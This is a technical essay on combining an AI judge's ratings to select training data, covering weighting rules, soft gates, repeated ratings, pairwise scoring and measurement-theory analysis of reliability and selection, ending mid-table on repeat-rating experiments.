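The pipeline excludes any example with a zero on any aspect and keeps each remaining example if its totals from the two judges average at least 8. If a question's answer does not follow from it but it earns full marks on every other aspect, it has 10 points, and only the rule about zeros excludes it. The scheme also implicitly gives extra weight to educational significance, which can contribute a third of the points. But a question with the minimum of 1 for educational significance and full marks for everything else still has 9 points and is kept.

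When Li, Lan and colleagues removed the whole filter, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.8 points on all six of their knowledge benchmarks. That supports having a filter, but it doesn't show whether its gates or its points were responsible for the benefit.

Each gate adds another chance of rejecting a sound example. If every check wrongly rejects 5% of sound examples and the errors are independent, three checks remove 14% of them. The five rules about zeros bring the total to eight checks, which would remove 34%. That loss matters less to a developer with tens of millions of candidates than to one with ten thousand.

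#### Criteria that depend on one another

Some criteria make sense only if another one holds. A response deserves little credit for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only to medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, point out that an ordinary weighted sum hands out the credit or the penalty regardless. Their alternative, GEAR, treats each rating as the probability p that a response meets a criterion. If criterion i depends on criterion j, GEAR replaces pᵢ with

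qᵢ = pᵢ × [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ],

where qⱼ is the probability for criterion j and λ is the share of the credit that survives if j fails. Lv and colleagues set λ at 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. They set it at 0 where criterion i doesn't apply at all without j. With λ = 1 the formula gives back the ordinary sum. With λ = 0 and yes-or-no verdicts it becomes a hard gate, which cancels all the credit for criterion i when j fails.

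Suppose a good explanation counts for little unless the answer is correct, so that λ = 0.2, and both criteria have equal weight:

| | Correct | Well explained | Ordinary average | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Response B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Response A's credit for explanation falls to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.40. The ordinary average ranks A, which is well explained but probably wrong, above B, while GEAR ranks B above A.

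Lv and colleagues tested the rules as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own responses. Across three benchmarks and three training runs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 66.4 with the ordinary sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with GEAR. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9, respectively. Lv and colleagues attribute the hard gates' lower scores to their brittleness when the judge makes mistakes. This finding may not carry over to data selection, because a model that learns by trial and error benefits from partial credit for a flawed attempt, whereas a developer filtering a large pool can take another example.

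### Leaving the weighing to the judge

Fixed weights treat all tasks alike, although clarity probably matters more in an answer to a beginner's question about loops than in a program that calculates drug doses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DnA-Eval*, had the judge propose weights for each question. The judge sees the question without the responses and gives each aspect a percentage. It then rates two responses on each aspect, in a separate call for every aspect so that one rating doesn't pull the next. Ordinary code computes the score of response i to question x:

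S(x, i) = w₁(x)r₁(x, i) + … + wₘ(x)rₘ(x, i),

where r is a rating. If the judge gives correctness 70% and clarity 30%, a response rated 6 and 9 scores 6.9 and loses to one rated 8 and 5, which scores 7.1. With equal weights it would win by 7.5 to 6.5.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested the method with four judges of that period on four collections of human preferences. It usually agreed with people more often than a directly requested overall score. The largest gain in percentage points was for GPT-4 on InstruSum, a collection of judgments about summaries, where agreement rose from 40.0% to 57.8%, excluding ties. They also tried having the judge combine its own ratings instead of using code. With ties included, this lowered agreement in 14 of the 16 combinations of judge and collection, and they attributed the drop to weak arithmetic. Current models are much better at arithmetic, but code still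 takes less computation and leaves a record of how each rating counted.

Weights that change with the question suit a choice among several responses to one task, because the same formula scores every response. They are riskier for ranking a whole pool, where a 7 based mostly on correctness and a 7 based mostly on clarity don't measure the same thing. The same risk would apply to SCoder's fifteen candidates, since each can come with its own problem to solve.

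#### The judge's own total

A developer can also ask the judge for a composite rating and use only that. This assumes the judge weighs the aspects sensibly, and it leaves no second number to offset a mistake. *UltraFeedback* (2023), a collection of about 64,000 instructions with several model responses to each, is an example of what can go wrong. GPT-4 rated each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique with an overall score. Developers use the collection to pair better responses with worse ones and train models to prefer the better ones.

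In late 2023 the data-software company Argilla sorted the preferred responses by overall score and found that some with a 10, the highest possible score, were bad and had very negative critiques. This mismatch suggests that the error was in recording the score rather than in GPT-4's judgment of the response. Argilla reported the problem to the maintainers and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples. While the problem was being fixed, Argilla used the average of the four aspect ratings instead of the overall score.

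The change had a larger effect than the fault can explain. According to Argilla, the preferred response changed in about half of all cases. Even if the 2,000 faulty examples all belonged to different instructions, they would affect only about 3% of instructions. Most of the changes must therefore come from ordinary disagreement between the same judge's overall scores and average ratings for the same responses, or from how each handles ties.

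Argilla trained a model called Notus on the new pairs, and it beat Zephyr, a similar model trained on the old pairs, on the AlpacaEval benchmark. This is weak evidence that averaging works better, because an Argilla employee acknowledged in a conference talk, *From GPU-poor to data-rich* (Berenstein, 2024), that the company had overlooked the presence of training data in the benchmarks. Averaging also still requires judgment when aspects conflict. *Helpful or Safe?*, a later analysis of UltraFeedback, argues that reducing its four aspects to one verdict forces a choice of values whenever the more helpful response is less safe.

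### More information from each rating

Combining aspects cannot separate two examples with identical ratings. The judge may nonetheless have been much surer of one of them. When a language model writes a rating, it first assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the digit it prints is often just the likeliest. The expected rating uses all the digits:

E = Σᵣ r·p(r),

where r runs over the allowed ratings and p(r) is the probability of each, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading text, uses a weighted sum of this kind, as Li, Liu and colleagues note. DEITA, a method for selecting instruction examples from the same year, applies it to small scorers of complexity and quality.

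Suppose the judge prints a 7 for two examples, with these probabilities:

| | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | Printed rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Example B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 7 | 6.7 |

For A the sum is 6 × 0.10 + 7 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.40 = 7.3. The judge nearly gave A an 8 and leaned toward a 6 for B. Unlike the decimals that weights produce, these decimals contain new information about each example. A developer can also combine the two methods by using expected ratings instead of integers in the weighted sum.

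The expected rating can hide the judge's uncertainty. If the judge splits its probability evenly between 2 and 8 because it can't tell whether the code handles repeated values, the expected rating is 5, the same as for an example the judge is certain deserves a 5. The method also needs token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. It is much less useful if the judge writes an explanation before the rating. Once the judge has written that the code fails on repeated values, nearly all the probability may fall on one low rating, even if a second attempt at the explanation would have missed the bug.

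#### Asking again

Repeating the whole call captures that variation, because the judge writes a new explanation each time. If the rating of example i has variance σᵢ² from call to call, the average of nᵢ independent ratings has variance σᵢ²/nᵢ. Averaging four calls halves the typical random error, and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter. At one cent per call, ten ratings for each of 100,000 examples would cost $10,000, so it matters how many calls each example gets.

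Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, observe that some examples need far more calls than others. The judge gives nearly the same rating every time to an answer to "What is 2 + 2?", but its ratings of advice about leadership can vary widely. Their rule gives the next call to the example with the largest σᵢ²/nᵢ, the one whose average is currently the least certain. With a total of B calls, example i ends up with about

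nᵢ = B·σᵢ²/(σ₁² + … + σ_K²).

For three examples with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 and a total of 21 calls, the rule assigns 16, 4 and 1 calls, which gives every average a standard error of 0.5. Seven calls each would leave the first example's average with a standard error of 0.76 and use most of the other fourteen calls on ratings that were already precise.

In practice nobody knows the variances in advance, so Saha and colleagues start with a few calls for every example, estimate the variances, and update the estimates as more ratings arrive. They deliberately estimate high so that an example whose first ratings agree by chance is still rated again. On two public datasets, the method reached the same worst-case error with almost half the calls that the nearest practical alternatives needed.

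Extra calls don't reduce systematic errors. Saha and colleagues allocate calls to minimise the largest error anywhere in the pool, but a developer selecting data might prefer to use more of them on examples near the cut-off, where they change more decisions. If the cut-off is 7, an example that averages 2 doesn't need sixteen ratings.

### Learning the weights from many small models

Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, let training results decide the weights, as Zhang and colleagues did for SCoder, but with many more and much smaller runs. They were selecting text for pre-training, the first and longest stage of a model's training. Each text had 25 scores, including word counts, measures of similarity to books or Wikipedia, and model ratings for properties such as educational value. The procedure has five steps:

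1. Draw a random set of 25 weights.
2. Select the texts with the highest weighted sums.
3. Train a small model on them and measure its loss on a separate validation set.
4. Repeat this 256 times, then fit a regression that predicts the loss from the weights.
5. Use the regression to search a much larger number of possible weights, and average the best sets.

The 256 small models had 18 million parameters each, and together they took less than 1% of the computation needed to train one model with 1.3 billion parameters. Rating the texts took about 1.4 times as much computation as training that larger model, but the ratings can be reused in other projects.

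This regression fits its purpose better than SCoder's, which compared whole datasets. Zhuang and colleagues selected data with a different set of weights in each run, so their regression estimates the loss that results from using a given set of weights, which is what the developer wants to know. It also allows for curved relationships, so doubling a weight need not double its effect.

They compared the learned weights with two simpler rules by training 1.3-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of selected text. The figures are average accuracy on eight benchmarks:

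| Rule | 4 ratings | 11 ratings | All 25 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 44.13 | 45.49 | 44.65 |
| Gate on every rating | 45.17 | – | – |
| Learned weights | 46.35 | 46.60 | 47.01 |

Random selection gave 43.78. The plain average got worse when the number of scores rose from 11 to 25, while the learned weights kept improving. Part of the reason may be that the 25 scores have very different distributions, so equal weights don't give them equal influence. The four ratings in the first column are a fairer test because they all come from the same judge on similar five-point scales. The learned weights still lead there by 2.2 points. The gate beat the plain average, but it rejected so much text that Zhuang and colleagues could apply it only to sets of four ratings.

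The educational value rating alone reached 46.16, which is higher than every plain average in the table and within 0.85 points of the best learned weights. Educational value also received the largest learned weight, 5.64%, compared with 4% under equal weighting. Writing style received only 0.05%. Much of the benefit over plain averaging may therefore come from ignoring unhelpful scores.

The method assumes that weights suited to a tiny model also suit a large one. Zhuang and colleagues found some support for this. Using models with 46 million parameters produced a selection that overlapped 94.6% with the original, and the weights also beat random selection for a model with 7.2 billion parameters, by 55.24 to 52.12. For fine-tuning, a model with 18 million parameters would probably be too weak to show which programming solutions are worth learning from. A developer would need larger models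 and so could do fewer runs, and with few runs, fitted weights may be no better than equal ones.

### Choosing between two texts

All these methods except the simplest gates begin with a number on a scale, and the judge has to decide what a 6 means. *QuRating* (2024) avoids the scale. GPT-3.5 sees two texts and chooses the one with more of some quality, such as educational value. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns the choices into scores. It gives each text a score s and sets the probability that the judge prefers text B to text A at

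p = 1/(1 + e^−(s_B − s_A)).

If the judge chooses B over A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the scores differ by ln 3, or 1.10. If it also chooses C over B 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the scores differ by ln 9, or 2.20. The differences add up to 3.30, so the model predicts that C beats A with odds of 27 to 1, or about 96% of the time, even if the judge never compared the two.

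Comparing every pair is impractical in a large pool, since 10,000 texts form almost 50 million pairs. *QuRating* therefore has GPT-3.5 judge a sample of pairs and trains a scorer to predict its choices. The scorer reads one text at a time and returns a decimal score. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) applies the same approach to educational text and compares scorers trained on 200,000 pairs. Its prompts tell the judge to ignore the length, language and order of the two texts, unless the criterion concerns the level or the audience.

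Pairwise scores have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 2 means only that a text probably beats one with a score of 1, not that the text is good enough. The scores are therefore better suited to ranking texts than to applying a fixed threshold. The formula also assumes that all the texts can be ranked in a single order. If the judge prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, no set of scores can reproduce its choices. A developer who collects comparisons on several aspects still has to combine the resulting scores using one of the rules in the table.

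| Method | How it produces the score | Used in | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Adds the ratings | Dong and colleagues | A point is worth the same on every aspect |
| Hand-set weights | Multiplies each rating by a chosen weight, then adds | Liu and colleagues | The developer knows which aspects matter most |
| Gates and points | Rejects examples below any minimum, then adds | Li, Lan and colleagues | The judge seldom fails a sound example |
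| Soft gates | Reduces credit when a prerequisite is doubtful | Lv and colleagues | The developer knows which criteria depend on others |
| Weights for each question | Uses percentages that the judge proposes | Li, Liu and colleagues | Only responses to the same question compete |
| Composite rating | Takes the judge's own total | *UltraFeedback* | The judge weighs the aspects well |
| Expected rating | Averages the possible ratings by their probabilities | G-Eval, DEITA | The probabilities reflect real doubt about quality |
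| Repeated ratings | Averages several calls | Saha and colleagues | Errors differ from call to call |
| Learned weights | Searches for the weights with the lowest predicted loss | Zhuang and colleagues | Small models benefit from the same data as large ones |
| Pairwise choices | Fits scores to the judge's preferences | *QuRating* | One scale can order all the texts |

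## What measurement theory says about a weighted sum of ratings

Long before anyone used a language model to rate training data, examination boards had to combine several marks into one. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) traces the theory they rely on to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on measurement error. The theory covers weighted sums in general, so it also fits a judge's ratings if an instruction example takes the place of the examinee and each rated aspect takes the place of an exam section. Its developers did not test this application. The worked examples of judges' ratings below use assumed numbers to show the arithmetic.

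### Ordered categories and equal steps

A correctness rating of 8 means that the code is better than code rated 7, but the rubric doesn't define how much better. Numbers that give only an order form an ordinal scale. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers also stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Summing ratings treats them as an interval scale, so the step from 3 to 4 counts as much as the step from 8 to 9. These steps probably don't represent equal differences in correctness. The lower step might mean one fewer bug among several, while the upper one might separate a program that fails on a rare input from one that never fails.

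Suppose example A is rated 9 for correctness and 4 for difficulty, and example B is rated 7 for both. B has the higher sum, 14 to 13. If the developer relabels the top correctness category from 9 to 11 to give flawless code extra credit, the categories stay in the same order, but A has the higher sum, 15 to 14. The rubric gives no reason to prefer either set of labels. One example scores higher under every relabelling that preserves the order of the categories only if it is at least as good on every aspect and better on at least one.

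In practice the damage may be small. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, predicted how professors would later rate graduate students from test scores, college grades and the selectivity of each student's college. Selectivity came as verbal categories, which Dawes numbered from 1 to 6. An equally weighted sum of the three predictors, each put on a common scale, had a correlation of 0.48 with the professors' ratings. The correlation for the admissions committee's own judgments was 0.19, though that figure covers only 23 of the 111 students. Dawes explains that a sum works well when a higher value on each predictor goes with a better outcome whatever the other values are, even if the relationship is not a straight line. Most aspects in a rubric probably meet this condition. Difficulty may not, because a problem far beyond the target model could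 teach it less than a moderate one, and no weight on difficulty can make the sum peak at a middle rating.

Real-valued weights break ties without adding any information to the ratings, and the size of the gaps between scores depends partly on the weights. *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2016) combines three questions scored 0 or 1 with two scored 10, 20 or 30. The weighted total has twenty possible values, and neighbouring values are from 1.5 to 12 points apart, so a 12-point lead can be the smallest possible in one part of the scale.

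### Weight times spread

An aspect affects the ranking only as far as examples differ on it. If the aspects are uncorrelated, the variance of the quality score is

Var(S) = w₁²σ₁² + … + w_Z²σ_Z²,

where σ_z is the standard deviation of the ratings on aspect z. The share of aspect z in the differences between scores is therefore w_z²σ_z²/Var(S), which depends on the weight multiplied by the spread. When aspects are correlated, the share becomes Cov(w_z x_z, S)/Var(S), a quantity that psychologists named the effective weight in the 1960s.

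Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the marks for publications have a variance of 7 and the other marks have a variance of 1, publications account for 7/9, or 78%, of the variance in the result. Teaching and administration account for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6%, but its own formula gives 1/9, and the three shares have to add up to 100%.)

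The same thing happens when a judge gives nearly every example a 9 for relevance. With equal weights and uncorrelated aspects:

| Aspect | Ratings | Variance | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 95% are 9, 5% are 8 | 0.05 | 0.8% |
| Correctness | Standard deviation of 1.5 | 2.25 | 35.7% |
| Difficulty | Standard deviation of 2 | 4.00 | 63.5% |

To give relevance as much influence as difficulty, the developer would have to multiply its weight by about nine. Dividing each rating by its standard deviation, a common way to give aspects equal influence, has the same effect. But then losing one point for relevance lowers the quality score as much as losing nine points for difficulty, and if the judge took that point off by mistake, a good example is discarded. An aspect that hardly varies is better dropped or used as a minimum requirement.

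An aspect's influence on the ranking depends on how much its ratings vary among the examples that compete with each other. Correctness may vary a lot across a whole pool but very little among fifteen candidates that the same model wrote from one snippet. Weights that balance the aspects across the pool can leave correctness with almost no effect on the ranking of those fifteen.

Correlation between aspects also changes how much each one influences the sum. Four of the aspects in SCoder's rubric concern the code itself: correctness, standardization, clarity and comments. Suppose each pair of these ratings has a correlation of 0.7, difficulty is uncorrelated with them, and all five aspects have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1. The variance of the sum is 5 + 12 × 0.7 = 13.4, because the four code aspects form twelve ordered pairs. Difficulty contributes 1/13.4, or 7.5%, of that variance, although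 it has 20% of the total weight. Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including two university rankings, and found that stated weights hardly ever matched actual influence. Because of the correlations, often no set of non-negative weights could have achieved the stated importance.

A wide spread of ratings also doesn't prove that an aspect carries information, since noise spreads ratings too. In Brennan's main example, an exam gives 60% of its weight to 100 multiple-choice questions and 40% to four longer answers. The longer answers account for 42% of the real differences between examinees but 68% of the error variance.

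### Reliability when errors are shared

Classical test theory splits an observed score X into a true score T and an error E, so that X = T + E. T is the average score an example would get if the judge rated it again and again, and E is the error on one occasion. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T, Var(T)/Var(X). The word "true" is misleading here, because T includes any mistake the judge makes every time.

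Lee and Harris give the reliability of a weighted sum with independent errors as 1 minus the ratio of its error variance to its total variance. One case is a sum of Z aspect ratings that each have a weight of 1, a variance of 1 and a reliability of r, with an average correlation of c between them.

1. The error variance of each aspect is 1 − r. Independent errors simply add up, so the sum has an error variance of Z(1 − r).
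2. The sum's total variance consists of Z variances of 1 and Z(Z − 1) covariances of c, which makes Z[1 + (Z − 1)c].
3. Dividing the first quantity by the second removes the Z in front.

The reliability of the sum is therefore

R = 1 − (1 − r)/(1 + (Z − 1)c).

With nine aspects, r = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the error variance is 3.6 and the total variance is 45, so R = 1 − 3.6/45 = 0.92. The combined score therefore appears much more reliable than the individual ratings, which have a reliability of only 0.6.

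The result depends on independent errors, which are unlikely when a judge writes one explanation and then gives all nine ratings in the same reply. If the explanation wrongly claims that a function crashes, several ratings will probably fall together, and a general impression of the example (halo) can do the same. Suppose the errors on any two aspects correlate at e. Each of the Z(Z − 1) ordered pairs then adds e(1 − r) to the error variance, and

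R = 1 − (1 − r)[1 + (Z − 1)e]/[1 + (Z − 1)c].

For e = 0.5, each of the 72 pairs adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the error variance, which rises from 3.6 to 18. The reliability falls to 1 − 18/45 = 0.60, the same as that of a single rating. Whenever e equals c, the two brackets cancel and R equals r, however many aspects the rubric has.

The two cases cannot be told apart from a single round of ratings, because the correlations between aspects are 0.5 in both. Cronbach's alpha, the most common reliability statistic, uses only the variances and covariances from one round. With equal variances it is Zc/(1 + (Z − 1)c), which is 0.90 here. That is slightly below the true reliability if errors are independent and far above it if they are shared. Qingping He's review for England's exam regulator, *Estimating the Reliability of Composite Scores* (2009), cites a demonstration that positively correlated errors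 make a version of alpha too high. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) reject this kind of criticism in *Part II*. They argue that errors are uncorrelated by definition in classical theory, so correlated errors cannot refute a theorem derived without them.

A developer can avoid that dispute by having the judge rate the same examples in two separate calls and correlating the two totals. In the example, the correlation would be 0.92 with independent errors and 0.60 with shared ones. Lee and Harris note that direct repetition needs few statistical assumptions. It also requires the investigator to decide what counts as a repetition, which might be another call to the same judge, a reworded prompt or a different judge.

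Whether a judge's stable preferences count as true score or as error can matter more than the number of calls. Suppose 50% of the variance in scores comes from differences that all judges recognise, 30% from each judge's stable preferences, and 20% from chance in each call. The preferences are part of the true score if the developer only cares about getting the same scores from the same judge, but they are error if another judge could have done the job equally well.

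| Ratings averaged for each example | Reliability with the same judges | Reliability with new judges |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one call | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One judge, ten calls | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Ten judges, one call each | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Calling one judge ten times mostly gives a more precise measure of how that judge rates, and high reliability doesn't show that the ratings are right. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran SCoder's scorer at temperature 0, which makes it choose the most likely token every time. Rating an example twice should give nearly identical results, and therefore a reliability close to 1, even if the scorer is badly wrong.

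For the same reason, reliability is a poor goal when setting weights. Weights chosen for reliability would favor an aspect such as "contains code", which any judge can rate consistently, over difficulty. He describes a finding that, for exams with two weakly correlated parts, changing the weights can make the total less reliable but better at predicting an outside result.

### Equal weights against fitted weights

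Fitting the weights to training results, as SCoder does, aims directly at usefulness. The danger is that the weights also fit the noise in those results. Dawes collected cases in which a regression had to predict an outcome from several measures, and compared its fitted weights with equal ones. The entries are correlations with the real outcome:

| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
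|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students' first-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The fitted weights always look better than equal weights on the cases used to fit them. On new cases, they predicted better only in the largest sample, which had 78 cases per predictor. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor to outperform equal ones.

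Equal weights do well partly because moderate changes in weights barely alter a sum. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, first considers one standardised predictor, meaning one rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Using a weight a instead of the best weight β loses (β − a)² of the outcome's variance. If the best weight is 0.9, any weight from 0.8 to 1.0 loses at most 1%. Wainer also considers several uncorrelated predictors whose best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaces every weight with 0.5. The average loss per predictor is the variance of that spread, 0.5²/12 = 1/48. (The paper gives 1/96 because its integral leaves out the density of the distribution.) With three predictors, the best weights explain about 81% of the outcome's variance on average, and equal weights lose about 6 percentage points of that.

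Ten uncorrelated aspects could not meet Wainer's conditions, since weights of that size would on average explain 270% of the variance. Aspects in a rubric are correlated, however, and positive correlation makes the choice of weights matter less. Dawes points out that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. The same calculation gives 0.93 if X and Y correlate at 0.5, but only 0.50 if they correlate at −0.5. Difficulty and "easy to learn" are probably negatively correlated, so their relative weights deserve more care than those of clarity and comments. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, similarly objected that the demonstrations in favor of equal weights used idealised sets of predictors.

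SCoder has ten overlapping aspects and twenty training runs, or two cases per predictor. By Dawes's rule, it would need 150 to 200 runs. As a rough guide to the problem, a standard result for ordinary least squares is that, with p normally distributed predictors, K cases and no constant term, uncertainty in the weights adds p/(K − p − 1) times the noise variance to the squared error of each new prediction. For p = 10 and K = 20 the factor is 10/9, so uncertainty in the weights adds slightly more squared error than the noise itself. With 200 runs the factor would be about 0.05.

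The scores used to fit the weights were probably very noisy. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison of synthesizers, code models trained on 40,000 examples from the worst and the best synthesizer solved 16.5% and 19.7% of LiveCodeBench, respectively. That gap amounts to about five of the roughly 167 problems used to fit the weights.

#### What ridge regression repairs

Ridge regression's penalty handles overlapping ratings well. Suppose a composite rating is always exactly the average of correctness and clarity. Then the weights (1, 1, 0) for correctness, clarity and composite give every example the same score as (0, 0, 2) or (3, 3, −4). Ordinary regression cannot determine which set to use, as a statistics lecture from Carnegie Mellon University explains, and the choice matters once the judge rounds a rating. For an example rated 6, 6 and 7, the three sets give 12, 14 and 8. Ridge regression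 with a very small penalty gives (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), the set with the smallest sum of squares, which avoids the extreme score of 8. The penalty also reduces the damage from noise by keeping weights small unless larger ones clearly improve the fit.

Ridge regression splits the weight evenly among the three ratings because that keeps the weights small, so an even split is not evidence that the ratings matter equally. A strong penalty pulls all the weights toward zero, not toward equal values. A developer who takes Dawes's results seriously could instead standardise the ratings and penalise the distance from equal weights, so that the weights differ only where the runs provide good evidence for it.

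These arguments make equal weights a strong competitor, but they don't prove that SCoder's weights are bad. A ridge model with a well-chosen penalty can predict a twenty-first dataset better than equal weights, and the plain average did worse in SCoder's one unrepeated comparison. But Dawes's equal weights apply to standardised measures, whereas a plain average of raw ratings gives the most influence to the aspects whose ratings vary most.

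### From whole datasets to single examples

More training runs would not cure the mismatch between fitting SCoder's weights to whole datasets and using them to choose among single examples. A little algebra shows why. Suppose that the training value of an example with rating x in dataset k is

v = a + b_B·x̄ₖ + b_W·(x − x̄ₖ),

where x̄ₖ is the dataset's average rating. The slope b_B describes how better-rated datasets differ from worse-rated ones, and b_W describes how better-rated examples differ from others in the same dataset. Averaging over the dataset removes the last term, since the deviations from an average add up to zero. A regression on dataset averages therefore estimates b_B and contains no information about b_W.

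The slope across datasets and the slope within a dataset can even have opposite signs. For example, three datasets might have average comment ratings of 4, 6 and 8, and the models trained on them might score 16, 18 and 20 on a benchmark. The fitted weight for comments would then be +1 per point, perhaps only because the stronger synthesizers comment more. But within each dataset, heavily commented examples might tend to be trivial, so that each extra point for comments lowers the training value by 0.5. In the middle dataset, an example rated 8 would then be worth 17 and an example rated 4 would be worth 19. Both values are consistent with the dataset's average of 18, but the fitted weight selects the example rated 8, which is worth less. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy.

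Ranking candidates with such weights assumes that b_W and b_B are equal, or at least roughly proportional across aspects. That seems reasonable for correctness, because faulty code should do harm wherever it appears, but much less certain for comments, clarity and difficulty. A developer can avoid the assumption by following Meta-rater's design and using different weights to select each training set from the same candidates.

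### What selection can gain

Suppose the quality score S and the training value Q of an example both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, follow a joint normal distribution, and have a correlation ρ. An example with score s then has an expected value of ρs. If the developer keeps the top fraction p, the average score of the selected examples is φ(t)/p, where t is the cut-off and φ is the height of the normal curve. Their average value is

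ρ·φ(t)/p.

For the top 10%, t is 1.28 and φ(t) is 0.1755, so the average score of the selected examples is 0.1755 / 0.10 = 1.755. With a correlation of 0.4, their average value is 0.4 × 1.755 = 0.70 standard deviations above the pool's average.

| Share kept | Average score | Gain if ρ = 0.2 | Gain if ρ = 0.4 | Gain if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
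| 1% | 2.67 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.13 |

A correlation of 0.4 between score and training value gives a useful gain when the pool is large, but the selection still includes many poor examples. About 23% of the selected tenth have below-average training value, compared with 50% of the pool. Doubling the correlation doubles the gain, whereas keeping 1% of the pool instead of 10% raises it by only about half.

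Reliability limits ρ, the correlation between the observed score and training value. Lee and Harris define the reliability coefficient R as the squared correlation between observed and true scores, so ρ is √R times the true score's correlation with training value. If the true score's correlation is 0.5, ρ is 0.39 at a reliability of 0.60, 0.48 at 0.92, and 0.50 at perfect reliability. Beyond a certain point, extra calls to the judge therefore raise ρ less than a rubric that measures something more relevant would.

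The normal model overestimates the gain from selection at the top of the scale. If a judge gives a fifth of the pool its highest rating, 9, then the selected tenth is a random half of that fifth, and stricter selection brings no further gain.

### Why the winner of fifteen is overrated

Errors average zero over all the candidates but not over the winners. Lee and Harris state that the errors in any group average zero unless its members were selected by their observed scores. A candidate can win because it is good or because the judge scored it too high, and both usually contribute to the highest of fifteen scores.

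Under the normal model, the highest of fifteen independent scores lies on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. The expected true score of a candidate with score s is Rs, so at a reliability of 0.6 the winner's true score averages 0.6 × 1.74 = 1.04 standard deviations above the mean, and the other 0.69 is luck. If the candidates' scores average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner's score will average 6.87. Because of regression to the mean, a fresh rating of the winner would average 6.52.

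Adding candidates makes the winner better but also more overrated. With 100 candidates instead of fifteen, the winner's score rises to 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, of which 1.50 is real and 1.00 is luck. Picking the highest score is still the best choice if all the candidates' scores are equally reliable. If some candidates receive more erratic ratings than others, those candidates win too often.

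Reliability is usually lower among candidates for one snippet than across the whole pool. Suppose that across the pool, true scores have a variance of 0.6 and errors have a variance of 0.4. If two thirds of the true variance lies between snippets, only 0.2 remains within each one, while the error variance is still 0.4. Reliability then drops from 0.6 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33, and two thirds of the winner's apparent lead is luck. Landesberg's judge was much less accurate among responses to the same prompt than across prompts.

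The winners' average score therefore overestimates their quality, and a developer who applies a threshold to it will accept too many. Rating the winners again in a separate call corrects the error due to chance, but not the error due to a consistent bias, such as one toward long comments.

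## Experiments that score the same data again

If a judge gives an example a 6 and later gives the same example an 8, the change cannot come from the example. Researchers can therefore test a judge without an answer key by scoring the same example again and measuring how much the ratings change, although this cannot show which rating is right. If they run the same prompt again, any change is noise. If they change one part of the procedure, such as the scale, the wording or the list of aspects, the change in ratings shows how sensitive the judge is to choices unrelated to the example's quality.

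Most of these experiments used chatbot answers or student essays rather than training examples, and several used small open models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. The mechanisms should carry over to training data, but the exact figures may not.

### Ten runs of the same prompt

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, took 5,000 prompts from the Tülu collection of preference data, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Twelve open judges rated the responses on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, ten times each. The temperature was 0.7, so repeated ratings of the same response could differ.

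For each response, Girrbach and colleagues found the judge's most common rating and counted how many of the ten ratings matched it. Ratings from the most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, matched it 70–80% of the time, while those from Llama 8B and Prometheus 2 7B matched it only 40–50% of the time. This inconsistency matters more because the ratings cluster near the top of the scale, and an error of one point can reverse the order of a good and a bad response that are a point apart. Preferred responses often averaged above 8 out of 10, and even rejected responses averaged between 7 and 8 when Qwen2.5 70B and Selene rated them.

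Crowding also produces ties. The table gives the percentage of pairs that three of the judges put in the right order, tied or put in the wrong order, taking GPT-4's preferences as correct:

| Judge | Scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
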